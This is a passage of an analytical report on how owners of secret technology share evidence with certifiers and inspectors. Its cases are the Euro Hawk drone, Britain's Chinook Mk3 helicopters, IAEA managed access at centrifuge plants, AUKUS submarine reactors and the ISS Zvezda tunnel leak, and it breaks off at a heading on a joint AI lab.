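Two owners controlled the Euro Hawk's documents, and *R*, which in the model of the owner's choice is what an owner itself loses by refusing, was small for both. The American government lost almost nothing except some goodwill if a German drone stayed on the ground. The companies lost an order for four aircraft, which Grübel put at €600 million. Assuming a 10% profit, since companies rarely publish such figures, they lost €60 million. That was about a tenth of what the ministry expected the missing evidence to cost, so no company would have paid for the evidence itself to win such an order.

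The model was also too simple for this case because it assumes that the owner already has the information and that the only risk in sharing it is a leak. Here someone would also have had to pay to produce part of the information, and that expense would probably have been much larger than any loss from a leak.

Germany had meanwhile lost most of its leverage over the companies. Spatz told the Bundestag that the ministry had spent or committed 85% of the money when de Maizière took office in March 2011, and 93% by the time the ministry's leaders learned of the difficulties. A customer can withhold payment for missing certification documents if it has made payment depend on them, but Germany kept paying as it learned of the gap in stages.

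In November 2013 de Maizière accepted the advice of the government's lawyers not to sue for the money. They warned that Germany would have to prove its case, and that the damages were hard to estimate because Germany might itself be partly at fault. Even a victory might bring in little, because Euro Hawk GmbH was liable only up to its own assets and Germany had no claim against the two companies that owned it. The companies did bear some minor costs. Members of the Left party noted that the joint venture had been paying for the upkeep of the parked aircraft since the end of September 2013 without charging the armed forces.

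Some of the German money produced something useful, though the parties disagreed about how much. Grübel said that ISIS worked and could go into another aircraft. Arnold replied that it was practically worthless because nobody had tested it under operational conditions. In late 2014 the government estimated that making ISIS ready for production would cost €255 million, partly because the signals it had to intercept had changed over the previous ten years. Of the 34 soldiers the air force had chosen to operate the drone, 31 had completed the training, and most had gone back to their old jobs.

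Germany then considered buying the Triton, a naval variant of the Global Hawk, for the same task. It dropped that plan in 2020 because of doubts about certification in European airspace, and in 2021 it ordered manned business jets with a new listening system.

### NATO's drone from the same family

NATO bought five drones of a newer Global Hawk version for its Alliance Ground Surveillance (AGS) program, which uses radar to watch movements on the ground. Fifteen allies, including Germany, paid for them. The drones are stationed at Sigonella in Sicily, so Italy's military airworthiness authority had to certify them. Grübel mentioned this version in 2013 as a possible replacement for the Euro Hawk, if Italy approved it.

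The Italian authority also had to wait for documents. According to the introduction to a later parliamentary question in the Bundestag, the German government said that Northrop Grumman had caused a delay by not handing over certification documents on time. In the summer of 2015, according to the same text, the Italians expected that the first flight could take place in the spring of 2016.

Unlike Germany's certifier, the Italian authority received the documents and certified the aircraft. The first one landed at Sigonella in November 2019. NATO declared the fleet ready for initial operations in February 2021, years later than planned.

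One reason may be that the United States was among the fifteen buyers. Its government had to consent to the release of American design data and would itself have paid for a drone that could not fly, so its *R* was no longer close to zero. NATO was also buying a more mature product, which a NATO official described to Bölinger as an existing operational system, whereas the Euro Hawk combined an American aircraft with a new German payload. And Northrop Grumman had more to lose, since a failure in Italy soon after the German one would have damaged the Global Hawk's prospects with every other foreign customer. The public record does not show which reason was decisive, but all of them would have made the documents easier to get.

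### Britain's grounded Chinooks

A failure of this kind can happen without secrecy between states. In 1995 Britain ordered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters from Boeing for its special forces, at a cost of about £259 million, and expected them in service in 1998. Their new cockpit combined older instruments with digital displays that depended on software.

Boeing delivered the Chinook Mk3 helicopters in 2001, but Britain's defence ministry could not certify them for normal use because it lacked the evidence for the software analysis its safety standards required. Boeing had met its contractual obligations. The National Audit Office, in *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* (2008), traced the problem to the contract, which had not required software documentation that met British standards. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported the following year that the ministry had failed to specify that it needed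 access to the source code.

The ministry did allow some flying, but pilots had to stay above 500 feet and clear of cloud, where they could navigate by sight without depending on the displays. Limiting the harm a component can do is a reasonable response when one cannot check it. But the limits also made the helicopters useless for the job Britain had bought them to do, which was to fly special forces low over hostile country at night.

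Britain later accepted a similar lack of knowledge about the F-35's source code. A ministry can always decide to trust the supplier, but British certifiers would not do so for the Chinook's software, on which a crew's lives depended when flying in the dark.

The ministry spent several years on a plan to make the new cockpit certifiable, but gave it up in 2007, when British troops in Afghanistan were short of helicopters. It decided to remove the advanced equipment that distinguished the eight aircraft from ordinary Chinooks and fit them with the cockpit of an older Chinook, for which the certifiers already had the evidence. The audit office estimated that the helicopters would cost £422 million, or about £53 million each, and the taxpayer paid for the conversion. They entered service around 2010, twelve years late.

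## Centrifuge plants: inspectors admitted to secret equipment

An aircraft certifier has to know how a part might fail, which usually means reading its design. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their nuclear material out of weapons, have a narrower task at a uranium enrichment plant. They leave the plant's safety to national regulators and check whether anyone is using it to make bomb material. They can do much of this check by examining the pipes around the centrifuges, so the owners of some closely guarded technology have let them into the machine halls.

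### What a centrifuge does and why states guard it

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Reactor fuel usually contains 3–5%, and a bomb about 90%. To raise the proportion, operators turn uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges. A training manual from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States describes a centrifuge as a hollow upright cylinder that spins at high speed inside an evacuated casing. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, and fixed tubes draw off one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. Each machine handles very little gas, so operators connect thousands into cascades, in which each stage passes its richer stream to the next.

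A state that can build centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, with more stages in a row, bomb material. According to ORNL's figures, a centrifuge plant uses about one twenty-fourth as much electricity as the older gaseous diffusion process, which makes it easier to hide.

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them home. Pakistan built its bomb program on them, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The loss from a leak (*L* in the model of the owner's decision) can therefore include another state getting the bomb. Khan, however, had access as a contractor's employee, not as an inspector.

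### The Treaty of Almelo

In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop centrifuges together. The UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971) entitles each state to an equal share in the joint enterprises, which became Urenco. None of the three may exploit centrifuges commercially outside the collaboration. A government that wants to start its own commercial research on them must first offer the work to the joint enterprises, which have four months to accept it. Unlike the Eurofighter partners, who let each company keep its own specialities, the Almelo states pooled their research and kept the results from everyone else.

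A Joint Committee with one representative from each state supervises the arrangement and decides unanimously. It handles questions about secrecy and about safeguards, the IAEA's term for its checks on nuclear material. It also rules on proposals to send information, licences or equipment outside the three countries, so any one of them can veto such a transfer.

The three states promised not to help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and two of them, West Germany and the Netherlands, were such states themselves. The joint enterprises were not allowed to produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons. Inspectors from Euratom and the IAEA were to check compliance. A state could leave after ten years on one year's notice, but its duties on secrecy and safeguards would continue until the partners agreed on replacements.

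### Machines the host may not open

Urenco's owners later let the United States and France use their centrifuges. A 1992 treaty, reproduced in umweltFAIRaendern's *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), set up a framework for a joint venture in the United States. A 2005 treaty signed in Cardiff did the same for France, where the nuclear company Areva intended to use Urenco's process. The Cardiff treaty entered into force in July 2006, according to the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. The American plant, at Eunice in New Mexico, started up in 2010 and the French one, at Tricastin, in 2011. By 2015 the French plant had a larger capacity than any of Urenco's own, according to ORNL's figures.

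People in the industry call these black-box supplies. The host's operator runs the cascades, while a specialist manufacturer, Enrichment Technology Company, keeps the knowledge of how to build the machines. The Cardiff treaty, published by the UK government, defines classified information to include information "incorporated in centrifuge plant equipment and components". A French technician who cut open a rotor to measure it would therefore obtain classified information, just as if he had copied a drawing.

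The arrangement is practical because centrifuges run for years without internal maintenance, and operators commonly leave a failed machine in place. Both hosts already had nuclear weapons, so the owners had less reason to fear that a leak would give the host a bomb. They still had to worry about commercial copying and leaks to other states.

### What inspectors could not learn from outside

An inspector who stays outside the machine hall can still weigh the uranium cylinders that enter and leave the plant and analyse samples from them. The quantities have to balance. ORNL calculates that making 1 kg of 3% enriched product takes 5.98 kg of natural uranium and leaves 4.98 kg of depleted uranium. If a plant declares 598 tonnes of natural uranium feed, 100 tonnes of product and 498 tonnes of depleted uranium, the declared amounts balance.

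The accounts would remain in order if the operator brought in another, undeclared cylinder, enriched its contents to 90% and took the product out by a back door, because neither the feed nor the product would appear in them. To rule this out, inspectors needed to enter the hall or monitor it some other way.

The owners initially refused to let inspectors in. *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, from the American national laboratory PNNL, records a former IAEA official's recollection that inspectors asked to enter the Almelo plant and were told they could not. In his view, keeping inspectors outside was acceptable to the operator but gave no assurance that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too highly. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) attributes a delay of more than a decade in agreeing on a standard approach to disputes among states and inspectorates,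 particularly over access to sensitive areas. Because of the delay, the IAEA could offer other states less assurance about the plants than it wanted.

### The Hexapartite options

In the early 1980s, six states working on centrifuges (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) negotiated a solution with the IAEA and Euratom, which they called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. DFAT's *The Australian Safeguards Support Program*, an Australian government account, confirms that Australia took part with five other states and the two inspectorates.

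In an American contribution from April 1981, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues examined ways to inspect a centrifuge plant that the United States was building at Portsmouth, Ohio. They considered 290 combinations of instruments, places to put them and people to operate them, judged 84 relevant, and reduced those to ten candidate strategies. The options ranged from inspectors walking through the cascades with radiation detectors to monitors on the roof or behind ports in the wall, which would seldom require anyone to enter.

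The access required depended heavily on who installed and used the instruments:

| Strategy | Estimated visits inside |
|---|---|
| Inspectors carry portable detectors through the cascades | Weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors install fixed monitors in the cascades | Quarterly to annually |
| Inspectors combine fixed monitors and portable detectors | Quarterly |
| Plant staff install or carry sealed instruments, and inspectors check them remotely | Little or none in routine use |

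Having plant staff use sealed instruments would expose the least technology, but Gordon and colleagues thought it the most technically difficult approach, because an inspector outside would have to know that the detector was at the right pipe and had not been shielded. They rejected one version, in which an employee would carry a video camera around the hall, because the employee could misrepresent where it was. Fixed cameras were more credible because inspectors could verify their positions. Even if inspectors normally stayed outside, they might need to visit occasionally to confirm that the strategy's assumptions still held.

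The paper was one state's input to the talks, and Gordon and colleagues warned that they had not established that any of the strategies would work. But their analysis showed that keeping inspectors out of a hall meant relying on the plant's staff or on equipment that the inspectors had to trust. The United States cancelled the Portsmouth centrifuge plant in 1985.

Walker, who used government records from Britain, Germany and the United States, found that the three Almelo states' attempts to form a common position caused considerable tension and sometimes failed. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own agreement with the inspectors for the Almelo plant. Because the three governments shared secret technology, they all had a say in what inspectors could see at a plant in only one of their countries. Walker acknowledges that this slowed the negotiations,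 but argues that the collaboration's value in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, together with the approach that eventually emerged, outweighed the delay.

### What happens on an unannounced visit

The participants settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors enter the cascade halls a limited number of times without announcing the date in advance. According to the IAEA's design guide for enrichment plants, unannounced inspections now take place at random several times a year. Routine inspections are usually monthly, and the agency checks the plant's whole stock of uranium once a year.

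Managed access is an inspection under agreed limits that let the inspector answer a set question without learning protected details. She may follow a defined route past the pipework she needs to see, while barriers hide the owner's machines. She checks for undeclared points where someone could feed in or withdraw gas, for pipes leaving the hall that are missing from the declared design, and for changes in how the cascades are connected. She can make these checks without knowing what the rotor is made of or how its bearings work.

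An inspector can also measure the gas through the pipe wall. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a detector on the header, the large pipe that collects gas from a cascade, can indicate the enrichment. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012) describes a portable instrument that does this and a permanent one that sends periodic messages to the IAEA.

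The IAEA's guide accepts the owner's use of curtains or covers to hide equipment only where restricting access to a location cannot protect the secret adequately. A state has to give the agency information about the plant, but the most sensitive design documents can stay on the site under the seals of both the state and the agency, so that inspectors can consult them without taking copies. The safeguards rules also let a state draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive process step, and inspectors then account for the uranium that crosses the boundary.

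### What the visits can detect and miss

To see what inspectors are up against, consider how little of a large plant a bomb requires. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium at 20% or above, as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kg of uranium. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), calculated as

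*P* × *V*(*y*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*x*), where *V*(*c*) = (2*c* − 1) ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here *P*, *W* and *F* are the masses of product, leftovers and feed in kilograms, and *y*, *w* and *x* are their uranium-235 concentrations. If the operator starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.25% uranium-235 in the leftovers, producing 27.8 kg of bomb material takes about 5.4 tonnes of feed and 5,800 SWU. One large transport cylinder can hold that much feed.

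ORNL puts the Almelo plant's 2015 capacity at 5.3 million SWU a year. One per cent of that capacity could therefore do the job in about 40 days. An operator who started with the plant's own reactor-grade product would need far less time, because much of the enrichment would already be done.

Suppose that inspectors arrive on six random days a year, a figure chosen for illustration. The chance that at least one visit falls within a 40-day run is

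1 − (1 − 40/365)⁶ ≈ 50%

With twelve visits, the chance of detection rises to about 75%. This figure understates the system's strength in one respect, because an operator also has to alter the pipework before the run and restore it afterwards, and those changes may be visible for longer than the run itself. However, the IAEA now recognizes that some plants could produce a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium faster than the designers of the Hexapartite approach assumed. A ten-day run would escape six random visits about 85% of the time.

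Since 1996 inspectors have also wiped surfaces in the halls and sent the dust to laboratories. A few particles of uranium hexafluoride nearly always escape and settle on equipment, where they may remain after a run has ended, so a visit can detect earlier activity. The wipes create a new secrecy problem, since a laboratory could in principle look for traces of the materials used in the machines. They also cannot reveal undeclared uranium made at the normal enrichment level, because the dust would look the same. To detect that, inspectors rely on checking cylinders. They aim to have every receipt and shipment available for verification and to verify at least 20% of the flow, chosen at random.

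IAEA inspectors used both methods in Iran in January 2023. During an unannounced inspection of the underground plant at Fordow, they saw that Iran had connected two cascades in a way substantially different from what it had declared. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%, well above the declared 60%. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations. The inspectors had found the altered configuration without dismantling a centrifuge, but the discovery did not establish whether the high enrichment was deliberate. Iran was under much closer inspection than Urenco's plants, so the case is better evidence for the techniques than for a schedule of a few visits a year.

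Inspectors at a known plant also cannot find a second plant that the state has hidden elsewhere. The agency has to look for hidden plants in other ways, such as satellite images, trade records and environmental samples from other sites.

### How a narrower view lowered the owner's risk

Limiting access changed both sides of the owner's calculation. With the illustrative figures from the model's first example (a loss of 100 units and a 5% chance of a leak), the owner's expected loss from giving an inspector free access to the machines and drawings is 5 units. An inspector who follows a set route might learn only the layout of the pipes and the approximate size of the machines, which could be worth 10 units to a competitor. Even if she is just as likely to talk, the expected loss is 0.5 units.

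States can also object to particular inspectors, which might reduce the chance of a leak to 2% and the expected loss to 0.2. If the owner would lose 3 in confidence among customers and allies by refusing all access, it refuses free access but accepts limited access.

Most of the reduction comes from *L*. Vetting an inspector only helps if the vetting is good, but a barrier in front of a machine also works against a dishonest inspector. To use a barrier, the owner must be able to separate what the inspectors need from what it wants to hide. This is unusually easy with a centrifuge, because the evidence of enrichment is in the gas, which leaves the machine through a pipe, and the secret is mostly in the rotor.

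An owner has less reason to worry about what inspectors miss, because other states would suffer most of the consequences if someone used a hall that was inspected too rarely to make a bomb. The owner therefore tends to prefer fewer visits and more covered equipment than the public interest would justify. The IAEA had to negotiate access with the states that held the technology, and it has since added measures to make up for weaknesses in the model they agreed on.

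### Submarine reactors under AUKUS

The problem is harder when the secret object contains material that could be used in a bomb. Under AUKUS, a defence partnership announced in 2021, Britain and the United States are to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. British and American naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. The partners intend to deliver the reactors as complete, welded power units, which Australia would operate but not refuel and would have no right to take apart. They have said that removing the fuel would be extremely difficult and would make a unit inoperable.

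Australia has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities, and Article 14 allows Australia to use such material for submarine propulsion if it first makes an arrangement with the agency (IAEA, 2023). Ordinary safeguards would not apply to the material during that use.

The standard text on which Australia's agreement is based requires the state to keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempted uranium. But it bars the agency's consent from involving classified knowledge of the military activity. The text protected the reactor's design from the start, and later negotiators had to decide how the agency could confirm that the uranium was still inside.

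A welded unit helps with that. The IAEA treats plants that handle loose material differently from facilities where the uranium is in discrete items, such as fuel assemblies, and a sealed reactor resembles a very large item. Inspectors could identify the unit when it arrives, check for signs that someone has opened it, and account for it again at the end of the submarine's life. Opening it would also require special facilities, which inspectors could look for on shore.

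Inspection is difficult while a submarine is in service. It may serve for about three decades and spend months at sea, and its navy has good reasons to keep visitors out and its location secret. Outside estimates put the fuel of an American attack submarine at several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for many bombs. Measuring the fuel through the hull could also reveal something about the reactor's design. At a centrifuge plant, inspectors can measure the gas in a pipe away from the secret equipment, but on a submarine the radiation that would confirm the uranium is there comes from the secret component itself.

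In March 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026), speaking for the three partners, reported that the IAEA's Director General had issued his fourth report on the program and that detailed technical talks were continuing. The mission later said these talks covered how to define the area in which inspectors account for the material and how to inspect the new onshore facilities.

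China has been the most persistent critic. It argues that AUKUS would be the first transfer of tonnes of weapons-grade uranium from states with nuclear weapons to one without them, and that this conflicts with the purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It wants all IAEA members to negotiate the terms, instead of leaving them to Australia and the agency's staff. Other critics worry more about the precedent for other states. An article in InDepthNews warned that states such as Japan and South Korea could look to the arrangements for Australia and for Brazil, which is building its own nuclear submarine. The article also accused the AUKUS partners of initially claiming authority to set the standard themselves, then relenting under international criticism.

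The partners reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and provided for it. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, said in another statement that the IAEA has clear authority to negotiate in confidence with individual members, and that attempts to interfere concern the agency's whole Board of Governors. The UK government's *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors September 2025* (2025) objected to "repeated attempts by one member state" to put the matter on the agenda, and said these falsely implied that Australia was breaking its obligations.

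These replies are strong on the law, because the exemption exists and ordinary safeguards agreements also involve confidential talks, but they are weaker on precedent. No state had completed such an arrangement when Australia began negotiating, so its terms will probably be the starting point for the next applicant, which may be less trustworthy or lack a welded reactor from an experienced supplier. Other members also cannot judge from outside whether the planned checks would detect a diversion. The partners support sending the finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", with the Director General's technical assessment, but it is unclear from that phrase whether the Board would have to approve it.

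According to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, the agreement among the three states that entered into force in January 2025 allows Britain and the United States to transfer nuclear material and equipment to Australia only once the Article 14 arrangement is in place. Failure to conclude the arrangement would leave Australia without its submarines and its allies without an important customer, which makes *R* large for all three. The United States might still refuse to show inspectors the inside of a reactor, since the program could go ahead with checks that protect the design if the IAEA accepts them. Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating in June 2026.

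## The International Space Station: judging the safety of a partner's module

NASA is responsible for the overall safety of the International Space Station, and its astronauts live beside modules that other states built and control. Since 2019, air has been leaking from a short tunnel at the rear of Zvezda, a Russian module launched in 2000. NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, have shared a good deal of evidence about the leak but have disagreed about its cause and how dangerous it is.

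### Who controls a module

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states signed the station's Intergovernmental Agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998. The Dutch government published the English text in *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998). The European states count as one partner. Under Article 5, each partner registers the modules it provides and keeps "jurisdiction and control" over them and over its own nationals aboard. Each partner also owns its modules (Article 6) and is responsible for keeping them working (Article 10).

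Under Article 7, NASA sets the overall safety requirements and plans, and each other partner writes and carries out the detailed ones for its own modules. A partner may also decide a design question alone if it concerns only that partner's module and the agreed program documents do not cover it. The partners aim for consensus in the joint management bodies. Separate memoranda between NASA and the other agencies set out what happens when the partners cannot reach it.

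NASA therefore has a leading role but much less power than the French regulator at ITER, which can refuse a licence for the whole reactor. No outside body licenses the station. If NASA thinks Zvezda is unsafe, it can argue with Roscosmos, move its own astronauts or stop sending them.

### Safety data under Article 19

Under Article 19, each partner must transfer the technical data and goods that both sides consider necessary for its agency to carry out its responsibilities, and must deal quickly with requests from other agencies (*Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, published by the Japanese space agency, JAXA). Since Article 7 requires Russia to support NASA in its overall role, this duty seems to cover information that NASA needs to judge the station's safety. But Roscosmos has to agree that the information is necessary, and no partner has to break its own laws to supply it.

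The article sets looser rules for safety data than for other data. Partners normally exchange information about safety, and about how their modules fit together, without restrictions. If safety requires detailed design or manufacturing data, the owner still supplies them but may mark them as export-controlled or proprietary. The recipient may use marked data only for its work on the station and needs written permission to pass them to anyone outside its own agency and contractors. For example, a partner might send a hatch's dimensions unmarked but mark its welding procedure as proprietary.

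National laws can restrict the sharing of technical information or help a government to obtain it. In the United States, members of Congress worried that NASA was giving away too much. *Export Controls* (1999), from Congress's audit office, GAO, examined NASA's licences to export station technology, its plans to export encryption and the quality of its controls. In Canada, under the *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), a minister may ask anyone for relevant documents and go to court if they refuse. The judge can order disclosure if Canada needs the documents to comply with the agreement and the public interest outweighs the person's privacy. Officials must keep confidential information secret, but may release it if public health or safety outweighs the likely harm. A Canadian firm that made a faulty part would therefore find it hard to withhold information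 as a trade secret, but the minister could not use this power on a factory in Russia.

### From a hazard report to a decision

Suppose Europe wants to install an experiment containing a small tank of compressed gas. Its engineers write a hazard report describing what could go wrong, in this case the tank bursting and its fragments piercing the hull. They list the possible causes, such as overheating or a crack in the tank wall. For each cause, they name a control, such as a relief valve, and explain how they have tested it.

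A safety panel examines the report several times, usually at the early and final design stages and before launch. Its members ask whether the engineers have missed a possible cause of a hazard and whether the tests support the claims. A hazard that could kill the crew normally needs controls that still work after two failures, so a heater that might burst the tank could have three independent cut-offs. The panel can accept the report, ask for more evidence or record that the equipment does not comply, in which case managers decide whether to accept the exception. For some experiments, NASA lets the European and Japanese agencies run their own panels.

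The partner has to give the panel the hazard report, the test results and enough of the design to follow the reasoning. It can often withhold its manufacturing methods, because the panel can check that a relief valve opens at the right pressure without knowing how the factory made it.

Checking for backups works less well for a pressure hull, because a module cannot carry two spare hulls. Engineers have to show that the metal is much stronger than it needs to be, that the welds are sound and that any small crack will grow slowly. To check this, a reviewer needs to know about the alloy, the welding and the loads on the structure, and that information is much closer to what a manufacturer might want to protect.

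NASA accepted Zvezda with known shortcomings. In 2000 American auditors told Congress that the module did not meet requirements for noise, shielding against space debris and keeping its equipment working if the cabin lost pressure. Without the module the station could not have housed a permanent crew, so rejecting it would have stopped the program.

Since launch, each partner has certified the structure of its own modules. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) reports that American officials said they were confident in Roscosmos's process and in its ability to certify the Russian segment to 2030. It also lists the cracks in the Russian tunnel as a top safety risk.

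### Seven years of leaks

The tunnel, known by its Russian abbreviation PrK, connects Zvezda's living area to a docking port at the rear of the station. Russian Progress cargo ships dock there to deliver supplies and to raise the station's orbit by firing their engines.

| Date | Air lost per day | |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 0.5 kg (1.2 lb) | Discovery of the leak |
| February 2024 | 1.1 kg (2.4 lb) | Rate rises |
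| April 2024 | 1.7 kg (3.7 lb) | Highest rate recorded up to then |
| January 2026 | Too little to measure | Leak apparently sealed |
| June 2026 | 0.9 kg (2 lb) | New suspected leaks |

The 2019 figure is from NTD's *NASA Flags Cracks in International Space Station Tunnel*. The 2024 figures are from *Top 'safety risk' for the ISS is a leak*, a Space.com article that relied on the inspector general's report.

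The Insider's Russian-language report *«Роскосмос» законсервирует переходную камеру на модуле «Звезда»* gives the history of the repairs. The crew found the first crack in October 2020 and sealed it, along with a second one, in March 2021. By the end of that year they had found at least six, which they covered with sealant and plastic film.

In 2021 the NASA Office of Inspector General advised NASA to identify and reduce the risk from the cracks before agreeing to extend the station's life. NASA only partly agreed. Kathy Lueders, then NASA's head of space operations, replied that at worst the crew could seal off the tunnel and lose the docking port, according to SpaceNews. The US government extended the station's life to 2030 while the cause of the cracks was still unknown.

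After the leak worsened in 2024, NASA and Roscosmos officials met in May and June. NASA then gave the leak its highest risk rating, five out of five for both likelihood and consequences. Roscosmos had acknowledged the leak that February and said it was no danger to the crew, according to Time.

The leak was small. The station holds roughly 1,000 cubic metres of air, or about 1,200 kg. Even at 1.7 kg a day, losing a tenth of it would take more than two months if none was replaced. NASA was more worried that a crack might suddenly lengthen and tear the tunnel open.

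### What the agencies disagreed about

Bob Cabana, a former astronaut, chaired the American side of a joint committee that advises the two agencies on the station. In November 2024 he explained the dispute at a public meeting. Russian engineers thought tiny vibrations had probably caused metal fatigue, in which many small loads gradually open a crack. NASA suspected several causes acting together, including air pressure, stresses left in the metal by manufacturing, the alloy's properties and the environment. NASA thought the tunnel could realistically break apart, but the Russians did not. Cabana said neither side could prove its case to the other's satisfaction, and he urged them to consult outside experts.

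The two agencies could read the same leak data differently because a leak rate does not directly measure strength. In a simple textbook model, the force that drives a crack is

*K* = *σ*√(π*a*)

where *σ* is the stress pulling the metal apart and *a* is half the length of the crack. The crack runs when *K* reaches a limit that depends on the material, so the longest crack the metal can tolerate is proportional to 1/*σ*². If the stress at a weld is twice what the engineers assumed, a crack only a quarter as long will run. The cracks in the tunnel are irregular and close to welds, so the real calculation is harder. A team that suspects hidden stresses will nevertheless expect trouble much sooner than a team that does not, even if both accept the same measurements.

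Some of the evidence was unavailable to both sides, since nobody could bring the tunnel back to Earth and cut up its welds. Measurements in orbit could also be ambiguous. In June 2025 NASA detected a change in pressure that suggested the leaks might have been plugged, according to the Romanian report *Rusia nu a reușit nici după 7 ani să repare scurgerea* from Antena 3. But the pressure in a closed tunnel would also stay steady if air seeped in past the hatch as fast as it escaped through the cracks. The leak was back less than a year later.

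There is little sign that Russia's secrecy caused the dispute. According to the inspector general, the joint investigation included sharing sample metals, welds and Roscosmos's investigation reports. Public accounts do not identify any document that Roscosmos refused to give NASA. The model of the owner's choice would predict this openness. Zvezda's hull is a Soviet design from the 1980s, so *L*, the loss from a leak of its secrets, is probably modest, and Russian cosmonauts would be among the victims if the tunnel failed.

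The agencies also applied different standards of proof. NASA wanted evidence that the tunnel was safe, whereas Roscosmos wanted evidence that it was dangerous. When the cause is unknown, neither side can produce the evidence the other wants, so the answer depends on who has the burden of proof. In 2024 the agencies had not agreed on what leak rate would be untenable, so Roscosmos's confidence that it could close the hatch before the leak reached that point gave NASA little reassurance. Even an agreed limit would not have settled the matter, because a crack might spread suddenly and without warning.

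### The bracket

In the first week of June 2026, Roscosmos noticed that the tunnel was losing two pounds of air a day, twice the previous rate, according to Scientific American's *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks*. NASA wrote that Roscosmos decided to cut a bracket to reach a suspected leak, which could have increased the risk to the nearby structure.

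At 9:03 a.m. Eastern time on 5 June, NASA ordered five of the seven people aboard the station into a docked SpaceX Dragon capsule, including a European astronaut and a Russian cosmonaut who had arrived in it. The order lasted less than two hours, according to News Ghana's *Space Station Crew Shelters Briefly Over Russian Leak*. The other two cosmonauts were responsible for the repair. The plan changed at around 10:30, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule* (2026). Roscosmos paused the work to take more measurements, and NASA said it strongly supported the decision.

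Unnamed NASA officials described a much angrier dispute to Ars Technica. According to Futurism's summary of their account, communications between the agencies broke down as cosmonauts approached the tunnel with a saw. One official said there was "a very high probability of a bad outcome" if they cut the bracket, which carried part of the load. The decision to shelter the astronauts reportedly persuaded Roscosmos to stop. Roscosmos said there was no threat, according to Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026).

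The officials spoke for only one side, and Roscosmos may have had its own reasons to pause. But in both versions, NASA knew about the plan in time to protect its crew. The agreement left control of the module to Russia, so NASA could not simply forbid the cut.

### What a closed hatch can replace

The tunnel is a dead end with a hatch, which the agencies kept closed whenever nobody needed to go in. By late 2024 the crew also closed a hatch between the American and Russian segments while cosmonauts had the tunnel open. If the tunnel were closed permanently, NASA's engineers could ask whether the rest of the station would survive a weld failure, rather than whether the welds would hold. The first question requires much less knowledge of how the Russian factory made the tunnel. A joint AI lab might similarly isolate a component it could not check and assess whether the rest of the system would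 survive its failure.

As a last resort, the crew could evacuate in the ships docked at the station, following procedures they had practised, but this would not save the station. The inspector general also warned that NASA could not immediately launch a replacement if one of those ships was damaged.

NASA could not apply the same remedy to the whole of Zvezda, which supplies much of the station's life support. The station relies on Russian propulsion to maintain its altitude and orientation, and the plan to bring it down safely in 2031 depends on that propulsion too. Roscosmos had committed to the station only until 2028. Even closing the tunnel permanently would remove a cargo port and, according to the inspector general, require additional propellant. NASA's astronauts shared the danger while the hatch was open for cargo, but much of the inconvenience of closing it would fall on Roscosmos,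 which would have to unload its ships elsewhere.

By October 2026 there were reports that Roscosmos had given way. The Insider cited a Russian launch analyst, Georgy Trishkin, whose unnamed sources said that NASA had pressed Roscosmos to seal the tunnel. The spaceflight journalist Anatoly Zak, in *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*, also reported that the partners had decided to keep it closed. Neither agency had announced this, and on 29 October the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, denied the reports and said the compartment was working as before.

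The next cargo ship's route is better evidence than the anonymous sources. Kommersant's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС* reports that the ship docked in late November at Rassvet, a module that normally receives crewed ships. Eight of the previous 17 cargo ships had used Zvezda's port, and by rotation this one should have too.

According to Zak, the ship was to unload elsewhere and then move to the rear port, which is in line with the station's main axis and therefore the best place to push from. The hatches would stay closed during the manoeuvres, so a leak in the tunnel would not threaten the crew's air. But the engines' thrust would still pass through the cracked tunnel, and the two agencies had not agreed on how strong it was.

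## Proposals for a joint AI lab: what members would contribute and keep secret

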